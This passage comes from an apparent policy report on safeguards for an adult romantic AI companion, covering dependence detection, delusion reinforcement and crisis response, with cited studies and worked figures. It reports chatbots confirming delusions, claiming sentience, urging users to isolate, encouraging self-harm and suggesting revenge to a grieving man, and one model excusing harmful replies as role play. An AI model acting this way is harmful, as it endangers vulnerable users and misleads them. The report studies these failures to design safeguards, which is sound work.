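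Expressions of love that would be unusual in ordinary chat are routine in a romance. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for 14 possible signs of overreliance in 114 conversations donated by adult users of Character.AI and Replika. They found at least one sign in 63.2% of the conversations but observable harm, such as distress linked to the companion, in only 10.5%. Therefore, at most one in six conversations with a warning sign also showed harm. The most common sign was treating the AI as a genuine companion, which almost everyone in a romance with an AI does.

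Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether language models could find the signs automatically. At least one version worked reasonably well for 12 of the 14 signs. The models found no cases of the other two, which were saying that one doesn't need to talk to other people and returning compulsively to the AI. Both are among the signs closest to dependence, but the researchers had only six examples of the two combined.

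The researchers also excluded 41 transcripts that consisted entirely of role-play, because what people say in character may not reflect how they feel. But role-play would make up much of the conversation in an adult mode, so a detector would have to work on it.

### Sleep, duties and other people

Researchers who study problematic technology use look for loss of control and damage to the rest of a person's life. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) adapted a questionnaire that covers difficulty regulating use, interference with tasks and sleep, and hiding the habit from others. They gave it to 114 adults a year after asking them why they used AI.

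People who used AI to manage their feelings or work through difficulties tended to score higher on problematic use. Using AI for this purpose explained more of the link between people's earlier motives and their later problems than how often they used it did. Of nine personal characteristics, including loneliness and mental health, only age was reliably associated with problematic use. This is another reason not to screen people before giving them access, although the study was small and could have missed real differences.

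Some of these signs would not work in a romantic mode. Nearly everyone there uses AI for emotional reasons, so that sign would flag almost every user. Secrecy is also a weak sign, because people often hide erotic conversations out of embarrassment. Lost sleep, neglected duties and withdrawal from friends are more useful, since love alone doesn't explain them. *Barriers and Facilitators*, a review of chatbots in mental healthcare, cites research on Replika users who gave up sleep, meals and human contact to keep chatting.

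The largest of these studies, *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), supports treating withdrawal from people as a sign of dependence. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more engaged with chatbots spent less time with others in person, and those who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The links were weak, and all three measures came from the same survey, so people may have turned to the AI because they were already seeing less of their friends. Only about 4% of those still using chatbots described theirs as a romantic or intimate partner.

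A company can notice what users say about their lives and how their habits change, but it can't see whether someone has stopped visiting their sister. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how their use changes over time, may reveal more about dependence than session length. A user who used to log off at eleven and now talks to their companion at four every morning may be in trouble, or may have started working nights. Someone who says they skipped work to be with their companion could be speaking in character, so the system would need to ask.

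Satisfaction ratings could mislead a company, because Kirk and colleagues found that some people want a companion more while liking it less.

Whether users keep the limits they set for themselves may be a better clue to dependence. If someone decides to stop at eleven and overrides that limit four nights out of five, they are losing control by their own standard. The system can detect this by checking the time, without interpreting any romantic content.

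### How many warnings would be right

Even a good detector can be wrong most of the time when the problem is rare. Its sensitivity is the share of dependent users it flags, and its specificity is the share of other users it correctly leaves alone. The share of flags that are right also depends on prevalence, meaning how common dependence is:

*share of flags that are right = dependent users flagged / all users flagged*

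Suppose a service has a million users, and 0.15% of them are dependent, using OpenAI's figure for heightened attachment as a stand-in. A detector with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 1,350 of the 1,500 dependent users. It would also flag 1% of the other 998,500, which is 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its flags would be correct. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

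Dependence might be much more common among people who choose an AI lover. The table shows the results if 5% of them are dependent, and then if ordinary romantic talk also reduces the detector's specificity to 90%. The 5% and the accuracy figures are assumptions, because nobody has published real figures for a romantic mode.

| Dependent users | Specificity | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are right |
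|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 99% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 5% | 99% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 83% |
| 5% | 90% | 45,000 | 95,000 | 32% |

The detector finds the same number of dependent people in the last two rows, but misclassifying romance as dependence produces ten times as many false alarms. A company that tested its detector only on ordinary chat might expect 83% of its warnings to be correct when only 32% are.

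Whether 32% is good enough depends on what the company does next. Asking 95,000 people an unnecessary question would be a nuisance, but locking them out or contacting their families would be indefensible. Nguyen and colleagues similarly argue that more intrusive responses should require more evidence.

Asking flagged users a gentle question can also improve detection. Suppose the system asks all 140,000 of them about their sleep and other commitments, and their answers correctly identify 80% of the dependent users and clear 90% of the rest. That leaves 36,000 correct flags and 9,500 false ones, so 79% of the remaining flags are correct. The two steps together miss 14,000 dependent people. The calculation also assumes that the answers add new information and that people are fairly honest.

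### Reminders that may not help

The simplest safeguard is to remind people to take a break. OpenAI has added break reminders to long ChatGPT sessions, but its October 2025 account gives no evidence on whether they change behaviour. China's two-hour message to all users would be poorly targeted if session length is a poor sign of dependence. It would reach someone enjoying a long Sunday afternoon with a companion but miss someone who checks in for ten minutes at a time throughout the working day. Break reminders probably do little harm, but they shouldn't be the main safeguard.

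Reminders that the companion isn't human, which New York requires at least every three hours, are more questionable because most people already know they are talking to a machine, and knowing may not prevent attachment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on political persuasion, 98% of participants who saw no AI label still recognised that they had talked to a chatbot. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of companions and found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or a sense of obligation towards it. Adults may react differently, though the users in Chen and Hiniker's study also knew what they were talking to.

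Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that these reminders could make things worse, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. They think a lonely person may feel even more alone when told that their only source of support isn't human. The reminder could also encourage people to confide more, because many confide in chatbots to avoid human judgement, and confiding tends to deepen attachment. They fear that, in the worst case, someone might consider suicide as a way of joining the companion. They mention a young person whose final message before dying by suicide expressed that wish.

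This is an opinion paper, and nobody has shown how often such reminders do harm. The paper still gives companies good reason not to repeat them on a timer, particularly while a user is upset. A company that must send them by law could at least test the wording and, where the law allows, wait until the user is calmer.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do may be more useful than telling them that it is a chatbot. In the persuasion experiment, people were less persuaded when they knew that the chatbot intended to persuade them. De Freitas's later work, summarised in HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), found that people who notice manipulative intent are less likely to stay in a conversation out of curiosity. A notice could explain that a character's messages are meant to bring the user back, but the company might do better to stop sending such messages.

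### Limits, check-ins and human help

User-set limits have a better rationale than fixed reminders. Many people in the goodbye experiment were already trying to leave, and a limit would support that decision. An adult could choose an end time, a weekly allowance or days without the companion, and Mara could wrap up the scene a few minutes before the end. If changes took effect only the next day, the user couldn't cancel the limit during a love scene. Users could still open another app, and people who don't think they have a problem may never set a limit. The studies discussed here don't test whether such limits reduce dependence on companions.

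When someone repeatedly breaks a limit they set for themselves or mentions missing work, the system could stop speaking as Mara, mention what it had noticed, and ask whether they were happy with how things were going. The user could then set a new limit, get help or go back to the story. Nguyen and colleagues recommend this kind of graduated response, but they haven't tested it.

A check-in should ask about the user's life, not the AI's appeal, and then let the conversation end. In OpenAI's example of a good reply to a user who prefers AI to people, ChatGPT encourages human connection and then asks what makes conversations with it feel easier or better. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* objects that the question invites a dependent user to compliment the chatbot and keep talking.

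Making the companion less warm is risky. Attachment peaked at moderate warmth in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, so making a very affectionate companion slightly cooler could in theory make users more attached. The trial kept each person's model the same throughout, so it didn't test what happens when a romantic partner suddenly becomes distant. One user in Nguyen and colleagues' study was hurt when her companion stopped sending the poems and flowers she was used to. A safer approach would be to cut the behaviour that pulls people back, such as unprompted messages and constant questions, while leaving Mara just as affectionate when the user chooses to talk to her.

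Some people will need help from another person. OpenAI's head of safety systems told Platformer that the company was exploring ways to let users message an emergency contact or call a helpline by pressing a button. That would be easier than copying a number into a phone. But a helpline may not suit someone who is missing work but is not in immediate danger, and a friend, a support group or a doctor may be more useful.

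Referral can also hurt users who can't get the recommended help. When a companion in Nguyen and colleagues' study encouraged a woman to see a therapist, she replied that she couldn't afford one and was starting to hate herself. The system should ask what help is available to the user before recommending any, and offer a free option. Except in an emergency, it should not contact anyone without the user's consent.

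A romantic mode needs stronger rules on the companion's conduct than ordinary chat does, because a companion playing a lover has more opportunities to exploit guilt and jealousy. Experiments provide strong evidence that manipulative replies to a user's goodbye keep people talking, but only indirect evidence that banning such replies would prevent dependence. To detect dependence in this mode, companies should look for loss of control and damage to the rest of the user's life instead of affection. Moderate evidence supports this approach, but no one has yet tested such a detector on romantic role-play. Companies should respond to dependence with limits set by the user and occasional check-ins more than with timed reminders, though the evidence for these measures is weak.

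## Keeping romantic role play from reinforcing delusions

Mara can declare her love every night without deceiving a user who knows she is a character. The same words become dangerous if the user starts to treat them as evidence about the real world. Preventing this requires judging what the user believes, which is much harder than judging what a message contains.

### Fiction, mistaken belief and delusion

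The DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, defines delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* lists the manual's ten themes of delusion, which include grandeur, persecution and erotomania.

*Erotomania in Alzheimer's Dementia* (Odeyemi, Shafique and colleagues, 2025) describes erotomania as a rare syndrome in which a person is convinced that someone else, usually of higher status, is in love with them. The patient typically believes that the other person fell in love first. According to *An Epileptic Girl With Erotomania Using Carbamazepine*, the conviction centres on being loved, and the patient may not love the other person in return.

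In erotomania, the supposed lover has usually never shown any interest. A romantic AI companion does produce declarations of love, which the user can cite as evidence. *Induced erotomania by online romance fraud* describes what may be the closest precedent, a form of the syndrome that starts with a swindler's false courtship.

Most people who enjoy an AI romance know they are sharing a fiction. Someone who suspects that the software has feelings may be mistaken, but can still change their mind. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm model pushed ordinary people toward that suspicion. A user has a delusion if they are certain that their AI companion, Mara, is a woman the company has imprisoned, and take every denial as proof that the company is censoring her.

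### Nineteen people who came to harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) is the most detailed study of how such beliefs develop. The team, mostly from Stanford University, collected the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had reported it. Many came through a support group. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o.

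The researchers developed 28 codes, or labels, for what a message does, such as expressing suicidal thoughts or claiming to be conscious. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then scored every message for the codes that applied to its sender. To check the labels, the researchers coded 560 messages themselves, with three people rating each one. The model matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so they also calculated Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

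*kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)*

The model's agreement with the human majority had a kappa of 0.566, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. A similar measure of agreement among the humans was 0.613. The model caught 96% of the behaviours the human majority identified, but the humans rejected 39% of its positive labels, so the study probably overcounts many behaviours. The labels for romance from the chatbot and for claims of sentience were more accurate, each matching the majority on 19 of 20 messages.

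The paper gives inconsistent figures for how many users voiced romantic interest in the chatbot, with 19 out of 19 in its results and 15 in its recommendations. The 15 are most likely the users who did so at least five times, since a table in the appendix puts that share at 78.9%.

After a user voiced romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would express it too within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times as high. The probabilities rose by smaller factors. If sentience claims were spread evenly through the logs, about a third of three-message stretches would contain one, and multiplying the odds by 3.9 would raise that to about two thirds.

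Part of this link also comes from the definitions. The researchers counted "I love you" from a chatbot as a claim to have feelings, so a single affectionate reply could count as both romance and sentience. Users were less likely than usual to voice a delusion just after a romantic message (0.4 times the baseline). This may also be partly an artefact of the definitions, because the researchers didn't count sexual role play as delusional unless the user explicitly endorsed a delusion.

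Moore and colleagues also estimated how much longer a conversation continued after each kind of message:

*log(messages remaining) = a + b × (1 if the message is romantic, 0 if not) + c × (share of the conversation already over)*

Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the ratio of the expected remaining length with romance to that without it. The ratio was more than two, whether the romantic message came from the user or the chatbot. Claims of sentience also clearly went with a longer expected remaining length, but the size of the increase is unclear. The main text gives a figure of "more than 50%", while the caption of the accompanying chart seems to say the length more than doubled, as it did with romance.

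None of this shows that romance causes delusions. The researchers chose people who had come to harm, dropped logs without signs of delusion, and had no comparison group of contented users. Longer conversations also have more time to become romantic, and people who fall in love with chatbots may be people who talk a lot. The regression adjusts for how far the conversation had progressed, but not for differences between users.

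The individual cases are still a reason for caution about fiction. One person was writing a screenplay with the chatbot, had it play a recurring character and developed romantic feelings after it produced love letters. Another first asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with one of the chatbot's characters. A third was in love with the chatbot, believed that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs, and died by suicide while messaging it.

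### How the chatbots answered suicidal and violent thoughts

The researchers checked by hand every message the model had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 suicidal or self-harming messages and 82 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, chatbots acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%. They encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

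The chatbots did worse on violence, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper says in one place that they encouraged it in 33.3% of cases and in another that they did so in 17%. One man, who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, threatened to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he first try to resurrect her, then take revenge with her beside him if he still wanted to.

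The percentages are less certain than they look, because a machine labelled most of the replies. In the validation sample, human raters confirmed only three of the ten messages it had labelled as facilitating self-harm, and three of the ten it had labelled as facilitating violence. Even so, the reply to the grieving man is a terrible failure, and it happened because the chatbot accepted his premise that she had been alive.

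### What psychiatrists have found

Clinical records suggest that severe cases are rare, but they can't give a reliable rate. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients in mental health care at an American medical centre (*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, 2026). They found 28 (0.013%) whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use. They judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases, become the object of the delusion in six and triggered new symptoms in three. Clinicians often don't ask about chatbots or write down the answer, so the search must have missed some people. Moore and colleagues cite a similar review of Danish psychiatric notes that found 38 patients whom chatbots might have harmed.

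Of the 28 American patients, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. A sign-up question about past psychosis would have missed most of them.

*Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes the case closest to an adult romance. A 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history felt neglected by her husband and began confiding in a chatbot, eventually for several hours a day and often late at night. Its replies were so close to what she wanted to hear from him that she became convinced he was secretly writing them. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, sleep, less chatbot use and psychotherapy. A reminder that she was talking to an AI would have contradicted her belief that her husband was writing the replies.

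Other cases have more obvious alternative causes. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man who became manic after taking psilocybin, ketamine and cocaine. ChatGPT praised his "spiritual awakening" and discouraged him from taking the antipsychotic his doctors had prescribed, but they consider the drugs he had taken the more likely cause of his illness. In *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026), a chatbot falsely told a 13-year-old girl that someone she liked returned her feelings. This comes close to feeding erotomania, but she was a child and had a fever when she reached hospital.

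"AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) stresses that nobody has established causation. People in the early stages of psychosis may withdraw from others and turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, propose that chatbots make things worse by mirroring users' language, personalising content and agreeing too readily. A romantic companion would do the first two by design, but the theory is still untested.

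### When "you are real to me" stops being play

Suppose a user is role-playing a night on a balcony in Lisbon with Mara, an AI companion, and writes, "You are real to me." Mara can answer in character and ask the user to stay until sunrise, because a warning would spoil the scene without protecting anyone.

Two weeks later the user writes, outside the role play, "I know you're software, but you're real to me." The user has shown that they know what Mara is, so the system doesn't need to correct them. Mara can say she's glad the evenings matter to them. But the system should avoid a reply such as "I've always been real, you're the only one who noticed", which would turn the user's feeling into a factual claim.

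The next week the user writes, "You're real, and they make you deny it. If you can hear me, say 'harbour' tonight." They are now testing a belief about the world. If Mara works a harbour into the love scene, as a good improviser would, the user will take it as proof. The system should stop speaking as Mara and explain that it is an AI, that nobody is trapped inside it and that it would say the word only because they had asked. It could say that the feeling of closeness makes sense, then ask how they have been sleeping and whether they have talked to anyone about this.

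If the user says they were plotting a spy story, the romance can continue. If they reply that this is exactly what the company would force Mara to say, they are treating contrary evidence as confirmation, and the system should not resume the role that night. If they have quit their job to free her, they need a crisis response.

The useful signs are whether the user is talking about the story or the real world, whether they accept another explanation, and whether they are acting on the belief. When the first is unclear, the system can ask. Someone who wants to keep Mara may lie, so the system shouldn't treat one reassuring answer as final. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* and *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) both support judging whole conversations rather than single replies.

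### Banning sincere claims of consciousness

A narrow rule would let Mara declare her love in a story but bar the system from stating, as a fact about itself, that it is conscious, suffering, trapped or sending secret messages. A ban on every claim to have feelings would end the romance, because it would cover "I love you".

Companies can train models to make fewer such claims. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, an audit by Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), one rater noted that GPT-4o had claimed to be conscious and told the user to "stay with me", while another noted that GPT-5 had avoided claiming consciousness. In a larger test, *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave newer models 589 excerpts from the logs of 18 people who had experienced delusions and scored their replies. The table shows how often the replies contained delusional content, including claims of sentience,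 or expressed a bond with the user.

| Model | Delusional content | Bond with the user |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots in the original logs | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

The original figures are especially high because the researchers picked excerpts in which the chatbots had behaved badly. Companies have since released newer models, but newer or larger models were not reliably better in this test. A bigger problem for an adult mode is that the figures in both columns fall together. Users of a romantic companion want the bond without the delusion, and none of these models shows that combination.

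The exception for fiction could also become a loophole. In its reasoning, the model Qwen3.5 often justified harmful replies as role play or creative writing. In one case it reasoned that it shouldn't claim to be scientifically sentient, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love. The rule therefore has to depend on whether the user still takes the conversation as a story, not just on how the model labels it.

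A companion that says only true things could still mislead a user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) mathematically models a rational user talking to a chatbot that tends to agree with them. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduced delusional spirals but didn't eliminate them, because it could still select only the facts that supported the user's belief. For example, Mara could truthfully say that companies train models in how to discuss consciousness, and leave a suspicious user more convinced.

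### Reality checks that challenge the premise

A reality check should comfort the user without agreeing with the false belief, as clinicians try to do with patients who have psychosis. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can do this in 4,200 simulated conversations, using characters based on 40 reported cases. It paired each delusional conversation with one in which the user was equally distressed but not delusional.

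GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed delusions in fewer than 5% of replies, compared with 41% to 61% for four open models. When users were at risk of harming themselves or others, one small model, OLMo-3-7B, directed them to help in 37.2% of replies when no delusion was involved but only 8.3% when one was. It recognised their distress about equally well in both cases. The difference was linked to accepting the user's premise turn after turn, rather than to sympathy. This suggests that a romantic companion might stay kind while refusing to confirm a false belief, although role play may make this harder because it consists largely of accepting premises.

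The researchers also tried having the four open models make a private assessment before each reply. Assessing distress did not reduce confirmation of delusions. When the models instead assessed whether the user held a delusional belief and then wrote guidance for the reply, the odds of confirming a delusion fell by about 60%. In a separate study, *AI Psychosis* (2026), adjusting replies to a running score of delusional language also slowed the growth of that language.

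The weakest part of this safeguard is detecting delusions. OLMo missed 80% of delusional messages, while Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 62% of messages that showed only distress. Detection would presumably be even harder in love scenes. As with signs of dependence, the system should first ask a short question and break fully from the role only when the evidence is stronger. The break should also look different from the romance and leave out Mara's name and any pet names, so that the user doesn't think Mara is speaking under duress, though nobody has tested whether this works.

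### Fresh starts and limits on memory

Long conversations make models behave worse. In the replay test, Moore and colleagues found that models failed to discourage self-harm 41.1% of the time when 350 earlier messages were added, up from 30.0% without them. Adding 100 messages raised delusional content by about four percentage points, even after accounting for how often the chatbot had already produced it.

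Starting a new conversation should therefore help, but a romantic companion that forgets everything would be a poor one. Users also find ways to restore the old persona. One person in the original logs had the chatbot write a ritual message describing its personality, then pasted it into new conversations to bring "her" back. Several users feared that the company would erase a companion they believed was conscious, so an unexplained reset could reinforce the delusion it was meant to interrupt.

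Carrying over a summary, the obvious compromise, may carry over the delusion too. When Aquilina and colleagues had models summarise the conversation before each reply, the models directed users to help less often and tended to confirm delusions more. A safer memory would keep the sister's name, the user's sexual boundaries and the plot of the Lisbon story, marked as fiction, but would not record that Mara is alive. Users should be able to read and correct this memory, and the company should explain resets in advance. The replay test did not include memory features, so the case for this design is mostly reasoning from how models behave with long texts.

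### Romance by request

Moore and colleagues go further than any of these remedies, recommending that general-purpose chatbots not express romantic or even platonic interest in users, or misrepresent their sentience. They answer the possible objection that such conversations may be harmless fiction by citing one participant who began with fiction and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

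This is good advice for a chatbot's default behaviour. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet hasn't agreed to a romance and has no reason to think the chatbot's affection is role play. The advice is less convincing for an adult who has chosen a romance. In the researchers' summaries, AI sentience is a main theme for nine of the 19 participants and pseudoscientific theories are a main theme for nine, with some overlap, but romantic attachment is a main theme for only three. Banning sincere claims of consciousness would have addressed a more common theme than banning romance, which would have left most of these delusions untouched.

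An adult's informed wish for romantic role play also has limits. Someone who turned on the mode to enjoy a story agreed only to a story. If they come to believe that Mara is alive, that agreement no longer covers what is happening, and the companion restores their original choice by stepping out of role.

An adult mode should therefore keep the rule against affirming sincerely held false beliefs, but the company needs to build its detection and reality checks differently, because role play hides signs of delusion and makes the usual correction sound like part of the plot. There is moderate evidence, from simulations and replayed conversations, that replies become more dangerous when the companion accepts delusional premises and when conversations run long. The evidence that romance itself causes delusions is weak, and these remedies are untested with real users in a romance with a companion.

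## Responding to a crisis during an intimate conversation

A user who writes that they could only be with their AI companion by dying needs a quicker and firmer response than one who wonders whether the companion is conscious. OpenAI's estimates of suicidal conversations suggest that users of a popular adult mode would send suicidal messages every day. California and New York require companion services to have a crisis protocol, but they let each company decide how its AI should stop playing a user's lover during a sex scene.

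### How companion apps answer suicidal users

Companion apps have a poor record of responding to crises. In an early experiment, De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues sent more than 1,000 crisis messages to five companion apps (*Chatbots and Mental Health*). Smith and colleagues report that more than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. Those apps ran on much older models, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

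The most useful recent test is *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), in which a language model played six suicidal characters, from teenagers to an elderly widow, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Half the conversations involved suicidal thoughts without a plan, and half involved a plan. A second model counted harmful behaviours in the chatbot replies, such as confirming harmful beliefs, drawing the user away from other people or encouraging the plan.

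| Product | Conversations with at least five harmful behaviours |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bully character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

The companion apps did worst with users in the most danger. Replika averaged 6 harmful behaviours per conversation when the user had no plan and 18 when they had one. Character.AI's characters fully recognised the risk in 62% to 88% of conversations without a plan, but only 17% to 28% of those with one. Recognising the risk didn't always prevent harmful responses, since Grok recognised it in 85% of its conversations and still ranked among the worst.

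These figures are probably better for ranking products than for estimating how often real users are harmed. Six experts approved the definitions of harmful behaviour, but a single model applied them, and it may have rated replies as more harmful when the user's messages were more explicit. The researchers also tested Grok as an ordinary chatbot and didn't test any of Character.AI's romantic characters.

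*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) came closer to testing an adult mode by setting Replika to act as a boyfriend or girlfriend. None of its replies to active suicidal thoughts were harmful, and only 6.2% were harmful when the thoughts were passive. But judging by the percentages, each scenario had only about 32 replies, so the test could easily have missed a true failure rate of several per cent.

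Replika did much worse when the danger was less explicit. Its replies were harmful 46.9% of the time when a depressed user was withdrawing from other people, and 48.6% of the time in risky sexual role play. One reply was, "You don't need anyone else. I'm here for you." A company that tested only explicit suicidal statements could conclude that Replika was safe.

Families have made similar claims in wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI, Character.AI and others, alleging that chatbots encouraged users to isolate themselves and in some cases supported their suicidal plans (Consumer Federation of America, *No license required*, 2026). Liao and colleagues cite a lawsuit alleging that Google's Gemini drove a man to suicide. These allegations can't show how often such deaths happen or whether the chatbot caused them, but they give companies a reason to test for isolation as well as explicit talk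 of suicide.

### Thirty students who credited Replika

Some users say an AI companion stopped them from attempting suicide. In a survey of 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for more than a month, 30 (about 3%) said this without being asked (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024, *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*).

These accounts deserve to be taken seriously, but the 3% is not a success rate. The researchers didn't establish how many of the students had been suicidal, and they compared the thirty only with other Replika users, not with similar students who didn't use the app. They recruited from a list of app users, so they would have missed many people who had quit after a bad experience and anyone who had died. They also didn't ask directly whether Replika had made students worse, so any students it had made worse could have left this out.

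The survey also dates from late 2021, when Replika combined generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists and immediately referred users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line. The companionship, the scripts or the referral might have helped the students. The app was not programmed to initiate intimate relationships at that time.

404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?* reports that the survey's lead author runs an educational AI company and that Replika used the survey to promote itself. It also found users' screenshots of Replikas encouraging suicide or becoming aroused by suicidal messages. The survey is a good reason not to cut suicidal users off from a companion they trust, but it doesn't justify leaving the crisis response to the character.

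### Noticing the signal

People may tell an AI lover about suicidal thoughts before they tell anyone else. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) draws on written accounts from 53 American adults who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis. A third said they feared being judged by other people, and about as many had no professional or friend available at the time. One person's only support was a boyfriend, and they turned to AI because their problems were with him.

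A system therefore needs to check for danger throughout a romance, including during sex. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models playing companions and found unsafe behaviour in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven. Only 16% of the unsafe seven-reply conversations became unsafe at the first reply. The test covered many harms besides self-harm and put deliberate pressure on the models, but it shows that a safe early reply doesn't ensure that later ones will be safe.

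Companies shouldn't rely on a single detector. MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety* (2026) describes a review of 800 conversations with a mental health chatbot called Ash. Clinicians found 80 high-risk conversations that its detector had missed, but the chatbot had responded appropriately in 77 of them. A romantic companion is less likely to respond appropriately when its detector misses a crisis, because the model is playing a lover.

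### Deciding whether it belongs to the story

Death is common in love stories, and a user who asks for a tragic ending may be safe. The system can look for details from the user's own life, such as a real date, a real quarrel or a goodbye to a real person. If it still can't tell whether the user is at risk, it should ask one short question outside the story.

An agreed safeword would help some users. A specification in *RoleFUZZER* (2026) requires a model to stay in character during fictional conflict but to de-escalate at once if the player uses the word "lantern", asks to stop or shows real distress. A model that treats the safeword as a weakness within the fiction clearly breaches the specification. However, someone who wants to die may not use a safeword, so the system can't assume that a user who hasn't used it is safe.

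The system should ask the user to explain before it displays a hotline number. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user complains that automatic hotline messages interrupted conversations about their past and made them angrier. One complaint doesn't show how common this reaction is, but a question would at least have let this user explain.

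The system should stop writing the death scene while it waits for an answer. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports Transluce's finding that models increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in one reply. A model may encourage someone to seek support and still supply the suicide-related story they asked for.

### Pausing the sex

Sexual content should stop as soon as the system has reason to ask about suicide, even if it isn't sure the user is at risk. A pause delays a safe user by a minute or two. If the scene continues, the companion may reward a suicidal message with arousal, and the user may find it harder to answer a serious question honestly.

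A flat refusal could make the user think their desires caused the problem. The system should explain that it has paused because of what they wrote about dying, and that they haven't done anything wrong.

### Keeping Mara's voice or dropping it

Responding to a crisis during an intimate conversation is the hardest step to design. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that has spent months playing a zany alien friend. According to the paper, an abrupt change into an authoritative helper could be jarring, but trying to help a suicidal person while still playing an alien could be equally inappropriate. It recommends working out the answer with users, clinicians and people who have been through a crisis. Some of its authors work for a suicide-prevention training company.

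A sudden change in a companion's behaviour could hurt more when the character is a lover. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites research that likens such a change to a breakup. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who experienced scripted refusals as outright rejection. It warns that ending a supportive conversation abruptly may leave a severely distressed person isolated.

The evidence on refusals is more mixed than these accounts suggest. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked 32 users and 21 mental health professionals to rate examples of refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' averaged 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. Together, the two groups rated the immediate effects worse than the long-term ones. The examples came mostly from complaints in the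 news and on Reddit, so ordinary refusals might have scored better.

Staying in character also has risks. In Juneja and Lomidze's test, when the user expressed an intention to do something dangerous, 71.8% of Replika's supportive or mirroring replies were harmful. Replies that redirected the user or set a boundary were rarely harmful. In Liao and colleagues' test, Character.AI's therapist character did worse than its bully character, which suggests that a caring role doesn't make a character safe.

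Speaking as Mara, the AI's character, is especially dangerous if the user hopes to join her in death. Any loving reply from her could sound like an invitation to die, and even "stay alive for me" would make the user's survival part of the romance. The system needs to stop speaking as Mara, but it can stay warm. It could write, "I'm pausing the story. I'm an AI, and I'm worried about what you said about dying. Are you thinking about killing yourself?"

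The reply should draw on what the user has just said, so they don't have to start again with a stranger. As in a reality check, it should leave out Mara's name and pet names and say only once that the companion is an AI. The company can make this change less of a shock by explaining it when someone turns on the mode. Tang and colleagues' participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits early for similar reasons. None of these studies compares the two voices in a real crisis, so the case for a warm, plain voice rests mostly on reasoning.

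### Passing the conversation to another model

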